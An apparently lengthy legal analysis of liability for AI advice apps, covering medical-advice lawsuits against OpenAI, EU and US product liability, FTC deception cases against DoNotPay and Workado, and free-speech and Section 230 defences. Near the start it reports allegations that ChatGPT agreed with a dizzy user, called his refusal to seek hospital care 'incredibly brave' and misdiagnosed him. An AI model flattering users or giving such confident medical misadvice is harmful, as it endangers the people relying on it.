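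In June 2025 he became so dizzy while preaching that he had to stop the service. Paramedics thought his condition was stable. He alleges that ChatGPT told him that he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nervous system, and that resting in his recliner was the right treatment. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave". In July, hours before he collapsed, it described tenderness in his groin as very likely minor. Doctors then found massive clots in both lungs.

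Winters argues that GPT-4o's design caused these answers. He blames its tendency to agree with users, its memory of his religious beliefs, its warnings that faded over long conversations, and its failure to send him to a doctor. His argument fits Conway's distinction fairly well, since an app could repeat a warning whatever the conversation is about, but it works less well for the wrong diagnosis itself.

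He also has to prove causation. Two theories could support a claim, though they need different medical evidence. His doctors concluded that the embolism developed because he wasn't moving, so the advice to stay in the recliner may have caused it. But they also said that smaller clots might have caused his earlier dizziness. If so, he was already ill in June, and ChatGPT's mistake was to keep him away from a hospital that could have found the clots. OpenAI will presumably argue that a chatbot shouldn't be expected to recognise what the paramedics missed. It could also argue that he was careless to ignore his church, because a California jury can reduce damages for a plaintiff's own carelessness.

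One of Winters's eight claims relies on the licensing laws to show that OpenAI was careless. California presumes carelessness when a defendant breaks a safety statute and causes someone the statute protects the kind of injury it is meant to prevent. Winters argues that OpenAI broke the ban on unlicensed medical practice. He also relies on AB 489, the state's ban on false licence claims by AI, but it took effect six months after his embolism.

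Winters wants damages, automatic refusals to diagnose or recommend treatment, and a pause on ChatGPT's health product until auditors have examined it. OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT the day after he sued, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI responded publicly that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice*.

That article describes the suit as reportedly the first over harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot. But the family of Sam Nelson, a student who died of an overdose, had already sued in May 2026 over ChatGPT's answers about combining drugs. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a third case, in which parents allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule their daughter followed to reduce her anti-seizure medication.

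A plaintiff who wins damages must still collect them. Character Technologies is in bankruptcy, so anyone who still has a claim against it will probably have to share its remaining assets with other creditors.

### The new European rules

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 counts software as a product even if it runs in the cloud, which settles part of a question that American judges are still debating. Companies remain liable for defects that arise after the sale, for example through updates they control. The directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

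Injured people still have to prove a defect, their damage and the link between the two, but the directive makes this easier. If they present a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the defect or link is likely.

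The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as money lost on a bad share pick. The European Commission also proposed a directive to help people prove fault in claims over AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The directive's preamble says that information, such as the content of e-books and media files, is not a product, which is consistent with *Krone*. A provider could therefore argue that its software works perfectly and that only the information in the answer was wrong. That argument would probably fail for a health app because the app's purpose is to answer health questions, whereas the horseradish tip had nothing to do with the newspaper's qualities as a newspaper. National courts may still disagree until the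 EU's top court rules.

### A stalled American bill

In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would make AI systems products under federal law. People and state attorneys general could sue developers over defective design or missing warnings. As introduced, the bill goes further than the EU's directive because its definition of harm includes financial injury. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Holding AI developers liable still has support from both parties. At the end of September 2026 several senators called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, though their main concern was cyberattacks.

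### A lost $5,000 investment

Suppose a subscriber tells the example app about her savings, and it advises her to put $5,000 into a small battery company with "an 85% chance of beating the market this year". Six months later the company fails and her shares are worthless.

She can't sue under strict product liability in Europe or most of the United States because she has lost only money. Courts set this limit because one false report can cost thousands of investors money at once, and because one trader's loss is often another's gain, as hers was for whoever sold her the shares. Buyers and sellers can also divide financial risks by contract.

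Her remaining claim is negligent misrepresentation. She has a good argument that the provider owed her a duty, because she paid for the advice and the app generated it for her. The provider could reply that a private person who invests her savings isn't making a "business transaction" under section 552, and some courts might agree.

Proving that the answer was false would be harder, because the company's collapse is very little evidence about the forecast. She would have to show that the number had no sound basis, which means getting the provider's records and paying an expert to interpret them. She would also have to show what she would otherwise have done. If she would have bought a diversified fund that fell by 10% over the same six months, the advice cost her $4,500. If she would have gambled on another small company, it may have cost her nothing.

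Even a complete victory would barely cover the cost of the case, and a lawyer who works for a third of the winnings would earn less than $1,700. Federal investment law doesn't help much either, although the provider is probably an investment adviser. In *Transamerica v. Lewis* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that clients who sue under the Advisers Act can cancel the contract and recover their fees, but not their trading losses. After six months, she would get back at most $180 in fees.

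Her best chance is probably a small claims court, which in California hears individuals' claims for up to $12,500. The procedure would be similar to Moffatt's, but her facts would be harder. If she discovered that the provider had invented its track record, she could sue for fraud without having to argue that it owed her a duty of care.

### A delayed diagnosis

Suppose another subscriber has back pain and tells the app that she has lost feeling between her legs and can't urinate. A competent doctor would send her to hospital immediately, because something may be pressing on the nerves at the base of her spine and could damage them permanently. The app says she has probably strained a muscle and should rest over the weekend. She is left with lasting nerve damage that costs her $400,000 in care and lost earnings.

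Almost every step is easier for her. "You have strained a muscle" is a claim about her body at that moment, and a scan can show that it was wrong. Section 311 of the Restatement covers careless false information that leads to physical harm, even without a business transaction. The mushroom case might protect a general article on back pain, but this answer responded to her own symptoms. Because the provider advertised expert-level answers, she can ask the court to hold the app to a doctor's standard.

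The provider might argue that she described her symptoms badly, and there is some evidence that users do. ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026) summarises a randomised Oxford Internet Institute study of more than 1,200 people. Chatbots identified the condition in 94% of cases when researchers gave them the full details, but people who consulted the chatbots chose the right course of action less than half the time. Users left out symptoms and the chatbots didn't ask about them. A doctor is supposed to ask, so this is a poor excuse for a provider that claims its product has an expert's skill.

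She could still lose on causation. If prompt surgery would have given her a 75% chance of avoiding the damage, she has shown that the delay probably caused it and can recover the full $400,000. If she asked the app later, when surgery offered only a 40% chance, the traditional rule gives her nothing, because she would probably have suffered the damage anyway. England's top court applied this rule in *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), rejecting a cancer patient's claim even though a doctor's mistake had reduced his chance of surviving ten years from 42% to 25%.

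Many American states would instead compensate her for the lost chance, which at 40% comes to $160,000. But courts developed that exception for medical malpractice, and a provider that says its app is not a doctor would argue that the exception doesn't apply.

She could also claim that the app was a defective product. In the United States, that claim would depend on whether the court followed Conway and accepted the app's failure to send her to hospital as a design defect. In France, she could rely on the new directive if the app reached the market late enough. With $400,000 at stake, a lawyer could afford to hire the experts.

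The type of loss matters more here than the subject of the advice. If the app had made the opposite mistake and frightened a healthy subscriber into paying $5,000 for unnecessary scans, she too would have lost only money, and most courts would reject her product defect claim.

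## When is a claim of expertise itself deceptive?

Both of those subscribers would have to prove that an answer was wrong and that it caused them a loss. Consumer protection law applies earlier, to what the provider told people to get them to subscribe. A regulator can challenge the words "expert-level" without knowing whether a particular prediction is correct, but it needs to know what buyers take the words to mean and what testing the provider had done before publishing them.

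### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". In its Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to Congress, the FTC (1983) set out a three-part test for deception. A statement, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers, those consumers must be acting reasonably, and the statement, omission or practice must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

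The FTC doesn't have to show that the seller actually fooled a customer or meant to. Bilal Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's Office of Policy Planning, disagrees with much of the agency's recent thinking on AI, but in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) he calls it well settled that a company's motive is irrelevant.

The reasonable consumer does not have to be shrewd, but sellers are not liable for foolish misreadings. In a 1963 case, the FTC gave the example that the name "Danish pastry" isn't deceptive just because some people think all of it comes from Denmark. If a seller targets a particular group, such as people with a terminal illness, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings, one true and one false, the seller is liable for the false one.

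Opinions usually aren't deceptive as long as consumers understand where they come from and how far to trust them. They can still be deceptive if the seller doesn't hold them or misrepresents the qualifications behind them. The FTC also generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because people are entitled to rely on experts. So a provider that calls its app an expert loses some of the protection an ordinary opinion would have.

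The law also allows sellers some exaggeration, known as puffery. The FTC generally ignores boasts that ordinary customers don't take seriously, but it rejected a puffery defence from a company that had called a television antenna an "electronic miracle". Customers didn't take the phrase literally, but it made the company's other exaggerated claims more believable.

### Evidence before the claim

An objective claim about a product implies that the seller has grounds for it. The FTC's policy on substantiation therefore requires advertisers to have a "reasonable basis" for such claims before an advertisement runs. A company that writes "tests prove" must have the tests. If the advertisement mentions no particular evidence, the amount required depends on factors such as the harm a false claim would do, the cost of checking it and what experts in the field would consider enough.

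A true claim can therefore break the law. Suppose the example app's provider guesses that 70% of its health answers are correct, advertises the figure, and tests the app a year later. Even if the result is exactly 70%, the provider had no basis for the claim at the time. The FTC says suing in such a case is often inappropriate, but the later test is not a defence.

This rule fills a gap in the touting laws, which don't cover a provider that sincerely believes its system's inflated 90% figures. Under Section 5, the FTC could ask the provider for the records behind those figures and act if there were none.

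A company's knowledge matters for some penalties. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* lists practices the FTC has already found unlawful, including making objective claims without a reasonable basis. A company that receives the notice and then knowingly engages in a listed practice can face a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. Otherwise the usual result is an order to stop, often with a negotiated payment.

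### A robot lawyer and a 98% detector

DoNotPay sold an online subscription that helped people with parking tickets, small claims and similar problems. According to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company called the service "the world's first robot lawyer" and said that it could draft "ironclad" demand letters and contracts. ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises* reports that DoNotPay's site credited the *Los Angeles Times* with praise that came from a student's article on the newspaper's site for high schools.

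The FTC's main allegation against DoNotPay was that the company had not tested whether its service performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to assess its legal features. The agency did not have to find faulty documents among those the service produced, and it did not address whether software may practise law. In the final order, from early 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of the service. The order also bars the company from claiming, without evidence, that it can replace any professional service.

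DoNotPay settled without admitting liability and said the complaint concerned a few hundred customers of features it had dropped long before. No court therefore decided whether "robot lawyer" was a serious claim or a joke. The FTC seems right to have treated it as a serious claim, since the company put the phrase next to a list of a lawyer's tasks that it said the service could do.

 

Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing on general-purpose content found 53% accuracy, which is little better than chance if half the texts are AI-written. Workado said it had developed the tool with a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was trained to classify only academic writing. The final order, from August 2025, bars the company from advertising the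 accuracy of its detectors without "competent and reliable evidence".

Even if the 98% figure were true of academic papers, it would still have misled someone checking a blog post. A provider that builds its app on a well-known model therefore can't rely on that model's scores in other tests. It is less clear what evidence would be enough. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standard for AI performance claims is still developing and would probably involve information about both training and testing.

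State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own consumer laws. In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general said the figure was probably inaccurate, and the company denied wrongdoing. Pennsylvania's 2026 suit over Emilie also concerns false expertise, but the state sued under its medical licensing law.

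### Why the FTC cancelled its order against Rytr

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that drafted customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that this gave users the means to deceive shoppers, and Rytr agreed to an order to stop offering the feature. The agency cancelled the order on 22 December 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, after the White House told it to look for past orders that unduly burdened AI.

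In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the commissioners accepted that a company can be liable for equipping others to deceive. They said courts and the agency had already accepted this theory when a company supplies deceptive marketing material, when its product is inherently deceptive, or when it knows or should know that a customer will use the product to break the law. The complaint against Rytr fitted none of these situations, and the commissioners saw no other way to apply the theory to it. Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the FTC had never alleged that anyone published a false one. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, argued in a 2024 dissent that the same theory would condemn anyone who makes pencils or printers.

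The commissioners also rejected the claim that the service was unfair, because the complaint had not shown that substantial injury was likely and because a tool that drafts honest reviews is useful. Their argument is reasonable, though a customer who needs thousands of reviews is probably not posting honest ones.

Rytr's case was about what its customers might say. If a subscriber resold the example app's tips under his own name as the work of a racing expert, the provider could now cite Rytr in its defence. The decision wouldn't help the provider defend its own slogan. The commissioners cited DoNotPay as an example of the enforcement they would continue. When the FTC announced the decision, it repeated that it would pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their AI can do.

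### The FTC's 2026 proposal on accuracy

In July, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on companies that steer their AI systems' answers towards undisclosed ideological aims. President Trump had asked for it in a December 2025 executive order. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) points out that the proposal concerns hidden design goals, whereas earlier cases concerned what a company said its AI could do.

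The theory depends on an implied promise. According to the FTC, AI companies have told customers, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for the best output that technology and resources allow. Its evidence includes slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket". Sayyed objects that the slogans are puffery, and that slogans from several companies can't add up to one promise by a whole industry. He argues that if the FTC thinks buyers hear such a promise, it should produce surveys or other evidence for each company. The International Center for Law & Economics examined what the major providers claim and also doubted that the FTC would have a case.

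Sayyed seems right about hidden training goals, because a slogan about expertise gives no information about them. Users could more easily infer from "an expert in your pocket" that the answers are about as good as an expert's, which is the only belief that matters for the example app.

Another part of the proposal would help providers. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC does not consider hallucinations, or false statements an AI system makes up, deceptive in themselves, but misrepresenting how likely they are could be. On this view, a wrong diagnosis from the app would not in itself violate Section 5, but falsely advertising that the app almost never gets one wrong could. The public had until 31 July to comment, and even a final version would not bind the courts.

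### Stricter rules in Europe

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 works much like Section 5. A practice is misleading if it contains false information or its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, and if it is also likely to affect a decision to buy. Authorities can act without proving intention or negligence. They can also demand evidence for factual claims and treat a claim as inaccurate if the trader has none.

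The EU's top court confirmed in 2013 that being careful is no defence. An Austrian travel agency had advertised certain hotels as exclusive to its customers. The hotels had agreed to this in their contracts but broke the agreement without the agency's knowledge. The court held that the brochure could still be misleading. A provider that unknowingly passed on a false accuracy figure from the company that built its model would probably be in the same position.

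The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, including claiming that a product can help people win games of chance, whatever the evidence. An American provider with a real edge over the bookmakers could advertise it if its records were good enough, but a European one could not if racing counts as a game of chance. The directive doesn't define the term, though the EU's electronic commerce law counts betting as one. The ban is easy to defend for lotteries, which no product can help anyone win. It is harsher on racing, where skill exists, but it probably stops far more false claims than true ones because track records are easy to fake.

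Britain copied the blacklist while it was an EU member and kept this ban in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. But its Gambling Act treats betting on a race separately from playing a game of chance, which may explain why British advertising rules set out how tipsters can prove their records instead of banning claims about them. The bigger change in the 2024 Act is to enforcement. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to decide that a trader has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court first, which gives British tipsters who could ignore ASA rulings more reason to worry.

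### Expertise without a claim

A provider could delete "expert-level" and still convey expertise through the app's manner. American law accounts for this, because the FTC judges the overall impression an advertisement makes, including its pictures and sound. In a case about the painkiller Anacin, it found that the advertisements implied that science had proved the drug superior, although they generally didn't use the word "established". The FTC (2016) also considers format, because an advertisement that looks like a news article can mislead readers about its source even if every sentence in it is accurate.

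A character called "Dr Grace" who wears a white coat is an easy case, because the picture and the title amount to a claim of expertise. A falsely precise figure such as "a 73.4% chance" is another, because it suggests a calculation that may never have happened.

It is much harder to show that tone alone is deceptive. The experiment by Kapadia and colleagues found that people preferred advice in a financial planner's style even without a label, but this preference doesn't show that they were misled. The FTC once dismissed a complaint against a company that sold unmarked souvenirs in Alaska. FTC staff argued that buyers would assume Alaska Natives had made the souvenirs by hand, but had no evidence that buyers thought so. A regulator that objected to an app's confident tone would have the same difficulty proving what users believed.

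An experiment could show whether an app's tone misleads readers. Suppose 300 people read the app's answer about a rash and another 300 read the same advice in plainer, more hesitant words. If 45% of the first group and 15% of the second think a doctor checked the answer, the tone has probably misled about 30% of readers. That could be enough, because under the FTC's 1983 policy a seller can be liable for misleading "a significant minority" of reasonable consumers.

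The FTC could treat a confident prediction as misleading by omission when the provider knows the evidence doesn't justify that confidence. Suppose a betting app's system gives one horse a 55% chance and another 90%, and the app writes "This horse will win" about both. The app has withheld the probabilities, which a bettor needs to judge how much to trust each tip. The best argument against such a case is that encyclopaedias and textbooks also sound confident, and a regulator shouldn't police style. That argument is persuasive when the confidence matches the evidence. It is weaker when the provider knows it doesn't, because the FTC could object to the omission without taking a view on how confident software should sound.

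### What would support "expert-level"?

The provider would first argue that the slogan is puffery. That argument might succeed, since Sayyed classes similar phrases that way. But "expert-level" compares the app with people whose performance can be measured, much as "robot lawyer" did. The provider also charges $30 a month for a service that resembles what free chatbots offer, and the FTC accepts a higher price as evidence that a claim matters to buyers.

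The agency also examines a case closely before suing over something cheap that people buy often and can easily judge, because such sellers depend on repeat customers. The app is fairly cheap and renews every month, but subscribers can't easily judge it, because at one tip a day they would need well over a year to tell a good tipster from a lucky one.

If the slogan is an objective claim, the provider needs evidence for all three services. For the health answers, doctors could mark the app's replies and other doctors' replies to the same questions without knowing which were which. If the app and the doctors both answer 95% of the questions safely, the provider would need about 1,470 answers from each to show that the app is at most two percentage points worse, with the same error rates as in the earlier test of tipsters. Patients should type the questions themselves, because the Oxford study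 found that chatbots did much worse with real users than with complete descriptions written by researchers. The provider would also have to consider repeating the test whenever it changed the model.

For racing and shares, the slogan "expert-level" could be accurate and still mislead. Most professional fund managers do worse than a cheap index fund over long periods, and a skilled tipster can still lose to the bookmaker's margin. An app that matched these experts would be "expert-level", but many subscribers would take the phrase to mean that its picks make money. If that reading is reasonable and the picks don't make money, the provider is liable for it too.

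Publishing its record would be much cheaper for the provider. It could write, "Last season 30% of our tips won, and customers who staked the same amount on each tip got back 96 cents per dollar." The provider could support this claim from its own files, but few people would pay $30 a month after reading it.

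## Do free speech and internet immunity laws protect paid predictions and AI advice?

In the United States, a provider can also challenge the rules themselves, mainly by arguing that a rule violates the First Amendment or that Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields it because it runs an online service. Neither argument would help much if the FTC asked for the evidence behind an "expert-level" claim. These arguments matter more when a state bans a kind of prediction or advice without having to show that anyone lied.

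### Advice to a client and advice to the public

When the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Christopher Lowe, most of the justices avoided the free speech question. Justice Byron White, writing for himself and two others, had to answer it because they thought the Investment Advisers Act covered Lowe.

White accepted that a state can license professions practised almost entirely through speech, such as law. But he thought this power needed a limit, because otherwise Congress could declare editorial writers fiduciaries for their readers and stop "unqualified" ones from publishing. He based the limit on the relationship between speaker and listener. Someone who "takes the affairs of a client personally in hand" and claims to exercise judgment for that client is practising a profession, and the words are incidental to that work, much as the words of an offer are incidental to a contract. Without such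 a client, a licensing rule restricts speech itself.

Lowe's newsletters had no such clients. The SEC had good reason to distrust a man with his convictions, but its ban would have stopped honest and dishonest advice alike. White thought the ban was too broad even if the newsletters were only commercial speech. He would still have let the SEC require publishers to disclose scalping, so in his view the right to publish without a licence did not include a right to hide a conflict of interest.

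White's opinion didn't bind other courts, but several of them built the professional speech doctrine on it. In 2013 the Fourth Circuit relied on the doctrine to uphold the licensing of Psychic Sophie, a tarot reader. Tarot readers deal with one client at a time, so White's test puts them in the same category as lawyers, although no examiner could test their predictions. In 2014 the Third Circuit used the doctrine to uphold a New Jersey ban on conversion therapy, which tries to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a government to satisfy than strict scrutiny and requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

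### The Supreme Court rejects a separate category

In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the US Supreme Court declined to treat professional speech as a separate category with less protection than other speech, because it found no persuasive reason to do so. The case concerned a California law that required crisis pregnancy centres, which generally oppose abortion, to post notices saying that the state paid for abortions for eligible patients.

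They did recognise two situations in which governments have more room to regulate. A government can require sellers to disclose factual, uncontroversial information in commercial speech. It can also regulate conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech. For example, a state can make a surgeon explain the risks of an operation, because operating without consent would be an assault.

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court had to decide how free speech protection applies to a treatment that consists only of words. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counsellor in Colorado who treats clients only by talking to them. A 2019 state law barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a young client's identity or help with a gender transition. A counsellor who broke the law could be fined or lose her licence. Colorado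 argued that it was regulating a treatment, and that any effect on speech was incidental.

On 31 March 2026 the justices ruled eight to one for Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the "First Amendment is no word game" and that speech does not become conduct just because a government calls it treatment. The law also let counsellors express one view but not the opposite one, which courts call viewpoint discrimination and almost never allow. The lower courts had used a very lenient test, so the justices sent the case back for them to apply a far more demanding one.

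Colorado also argued that states have always policed bad care through licensing and malpractice suits. Gorsuch replied that licensing laws have traditionally covered the qualifications a person needs before practising, which does not let a state dictate a professional's opinions. In a malpractice suit, the patient has to prove that the professional breached a duty of care and so injured her. Gorsuch thought this demanding requirement may leave enough room for protected speech. Colorado, by contrast, could punish a counsellor for expressing a view even if it hurt nobody. Gorsuch also listed fraud among the few kinds of speech that governments have long been able to restrict because of their content.

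Under this reasoning, most suits by injured users are in a fairly good position. The subscriber whose nerve damage the app mistook for a strained muscle must prove a careless answer and an injury, as a malpractice plaintiff does. A statute that let health apps recommend a vaccine but not advise against it would have the same problem as Colorado's law.

### What the other justices said about *Chiles*

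Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the result but noted that a law could restrict a subject without taking sides on it. She thought such a law might not have to pass the strictest test in a doctor's or counsellor's office, where the regulation of care has to refer to what people say. The justices have not decided this question, and many rules for AI advice depend on the answer. A ban on AI systems that diagnose patients, for example, would single out a kind of speech without favoring one diagnosis over another.

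Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented. She cited Haupt's work on the knowledge gap between professionals and clients, and argued that patients can't sort through competing medical opinions for themselves. She wrote that the law has always required competence in a doctor's office, and that standards of competence necessarily favor some views over others. In her view, a state should be able to stop a dietitian from telling a patient with anorexia to eat less. She feared that the ruling could make treatments delivered through speech impossible to regulate.

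Gorsuch answered that the American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1952, so under Colorado's theory a state could then have punished counsellors for telling gay clients that nothing was wrong with them. Jackson replied that legislatures can change a law when medical opinion changes. That does little for clients who see a counsellor before medical opinion changes. Still, malpractice suits alone would be a weak substitute for professional discipline, since they begin only after someone has been hurt.

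Lawyers expect the ruling to reach well beyond conversion therapy. Bloomberg Law's *Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases* (2026) predicted that it could make it much harder for states to defend other rules on medical practice as limits on professional speech. A critical article in the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, warned that it endangered "countless" rules on what professionals say. According to the Free Speech Center's *Chiles v. Salazar*, one organisation that welcomed the ruling is suing medical boards in California and Washington over their policies on doctors who spread misinformation about COVID-19.

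### Free legal advice in the Bronx

A New York case tests the licensing of advice more directly. Debt-collection suits make up about a quarter of all cases in the state's courts, and defendants lose 70% to 90% of them by default because they never respond. New York created a one-page form on which defendants can tick their defences, but the boxes include terms such as "laches", a rule against unreasonable delay. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who aren't lawyers, including John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx, to explain the form to people for free. Both sides agreed that New York would treat this as practising law without a licence.

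Upsolve sued, and in 2022 Judge Paul Crotty applied strict scrutiny and temporarily stopped the state from enforcing its rules against the programme. The Second Circuit overturned that decision in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025). The judges agreed that advising someone on a form is speech. This gave advice more protection than White had, since he thought a general licensing rule for personal advice needed no First Amendment scrutiny. But they held that New York's rules need only pass intermediate scrutiny because they are neutral about content. The rules apply equally to people who advise creditors and people who advise debtors, whatever the advice is.

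On 6 March 2026 Judge Lewis Kaplan applied that test and ruled for New York. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reproduces much of his opinion. He pointed out that Upsolve could post its entire training guide online, including advice on when to tick each box, but couldn't apply the guide to one person's case. Upsolve said its volunteers would give reliable advice, but Kaplan called that a prediction and "beside the point", because a licensing rule has to work for everyone who might give such advice.

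On 30 March, the day before *Chiles*, the US Supreme Court refused to hear Upsolve's appeal from the 2025 decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). Upsolve has since gone back to the Second Circuit to challenge Kaplan's ruling. Shapiro, in *Amicus Brief*, says the main issue is whether New York must produce evidence that such advice harms people, which Kaplan did not require. The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents Upsolve, says his ruling conflicts with decisions that struck down other licensing laws. In August 2025 the Seventh Circuit found that a licensing statute failed even intermediate scrutiny, which gives their argument some support.

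*Chiles* supports arguments on both sides. New York requires a degree, exams and good character, the kind of qualifications Gorsuch described. But he also told judges to consider whether a law restricts speech in the case before them, and Udo-Okon only wants to talk.

The example app's legal answers are more like Udo-Okon's advice than like a training guide, because the app responds to one tenant's eviction or one debtor's form. But Kaplan's reasoning has a gap when applied to software. He stressed that New York does not prohibit anyone from giving legal advice, since anyone can qualify, and he mentioned an exemption for people who complete two semesters of law school and work under a supervised programme. An AI system can't enrol in law school or pass a character test, so the same rule bans software from giving legal advice unless a lawyer takes responsibility for the answers. A state could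 close the gap by creating a test that AI systems could pass.

### Rules on firm ground and rules at risk

Rules that ban a subject are the most vulnerable to free speech challenges. The Maryland court in *Nefedro* had already struck down a ban on paid fortune-telling under strict scrutiny, and *Chiles* makes similar bans harder for other states to defend. Pennsylvania's fortune-telling law is at risk if "pretend" covers sincere predictions. If Pennsylvania's courts limit the law to people who lie for money, it is just a fraud law and will probably survive.

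Licensing fortune-tellers is also harder to defend now than when Psychic Sophie lost, because the Fourth Circuit relied on a doctrine that the US Supreme Court has since rejected. Her county issued permits without testing applicants' qualifications, so its permit seems unlike the licences Gorsuch described. The county could still argue that it was only checking for criminals in a business with a history of fraud, and Kagan's more flexible approach might help it.

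Whether free speech law permits New York's bill S7263 may depend on how courts read its ban on "substantive" chatbot answers. If the ban covers only advice on a user's own legal problem, the state can rely on *Upsolve*. If it also covers a general explanation of how eviction works, New York would be banning chatbots from giving users information that any self-help book may contain.

Laws against lying to get money are much safer from free speech challenges. California's touting statute, for example, comes close to ordinary fraud. But the exception for fraud doesn't cover every false statement. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military honours, and most of the justices declined to treat false statements in general as unprotected speech. A law that punished a tipster whenever his horse lost would be even harder to defend,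 since he may have believed his tip.

A ban on falsely claiming to hold a licence also has a strong defence against a free speech challenge when it protects someone paying for health advice. The ban is harder to apply to fiction, such as Character.AI's role-playing characters, but the example app sells its health answers as real.

Misleading advertising gets no First Amendment protection in the United States, so the FTC can act against the slogan "expert-level" if it misleads buyers. Jackson worried about a Kansas rule that stops counsellors from "making claims of professional superiority that one cannot substantiate", but that rule is probably safe because it mostly concerns how counsellors sell their services. A state could probably also require tipsters to publish their full records, because the number of winning tips is a fact they can look up.

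### Is a chatbot's answer anyone's speech?

A provider can use the First Amendment only if its system's answers count as speech or it can rely on someone else's rights. The leading decision is Judge Anne Conway's order in the suit over Sewell Setzer's death. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the defendants compared Character.AI's characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. In May 2025, Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", Cheddar reported.

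The argument for protection starts with the people who make the system, who choose its training data, write its instructions and decide which answers it should prefer. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises Conway's analysis as cursory and says courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also argues that she was wrong.

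The argument against protection is that nobody chose the words. A video game's writers choose its characters' lines, but OpenAI's staff did not decide to tell Scott Winters that staying in his recliner was brave. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in a 2024 case about social media feeds, when she asked whether a human being makes an expressive choice if a company leaves the decision to an AI tool. Providers weaken their case for protection when they answer licensing claims by saying that a chatbot is a tool with no knowledge or skill. A tool can produce protected speech, as a printing press does, but only when somebody uses it to say something.

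Courts may be able to avoid this question by considering the listener's rights. In 1976 the US Supreme Court struck down Virginia's ban on advertising prescription drug prices, holding that the consumers who brought the case had a right to receive the information. Conway similarly held that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive the characters' "speech".

Listeners' rights apply quite well to paid advice. A tenant who wants to know her defences has an interest in the answer whether a lawyer, a book or a language model wrote it, and a law that kept the answer from her would need a good justification. But she has no interest in receiving an invented licence number or a made-up record of winning tips. Jackson similarly thought that patients benefit only from medical advice that meets professional standards. After *Chiles*, few of her colleagues are likely to accept that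 view.

The case that raised the question will probably not answer it. FIRE notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a suit. Calvert (2026) reported in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* that this suit was likely to end in a settlement. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner still considers the status of AI output unsettled and expects the First Amendment to become a more important defence than Section 230.

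Even a clear ruling that AI output is speech would not end most claims for damages. Patients can sue doctors for misdiagnoses, which are also speech. The ruling would matter more for laws such as Illinois's ban on AI therapy, because the state would have to justify restricting speech.

### Section 230 and text that a chatbot writes

Congress passed Section 230 so that websites would not be liable for everything their users post. The statute bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. If a subscriber posts a fraudulent tip on a betting forum, a victim can sue the subscriber but generally not the forum.

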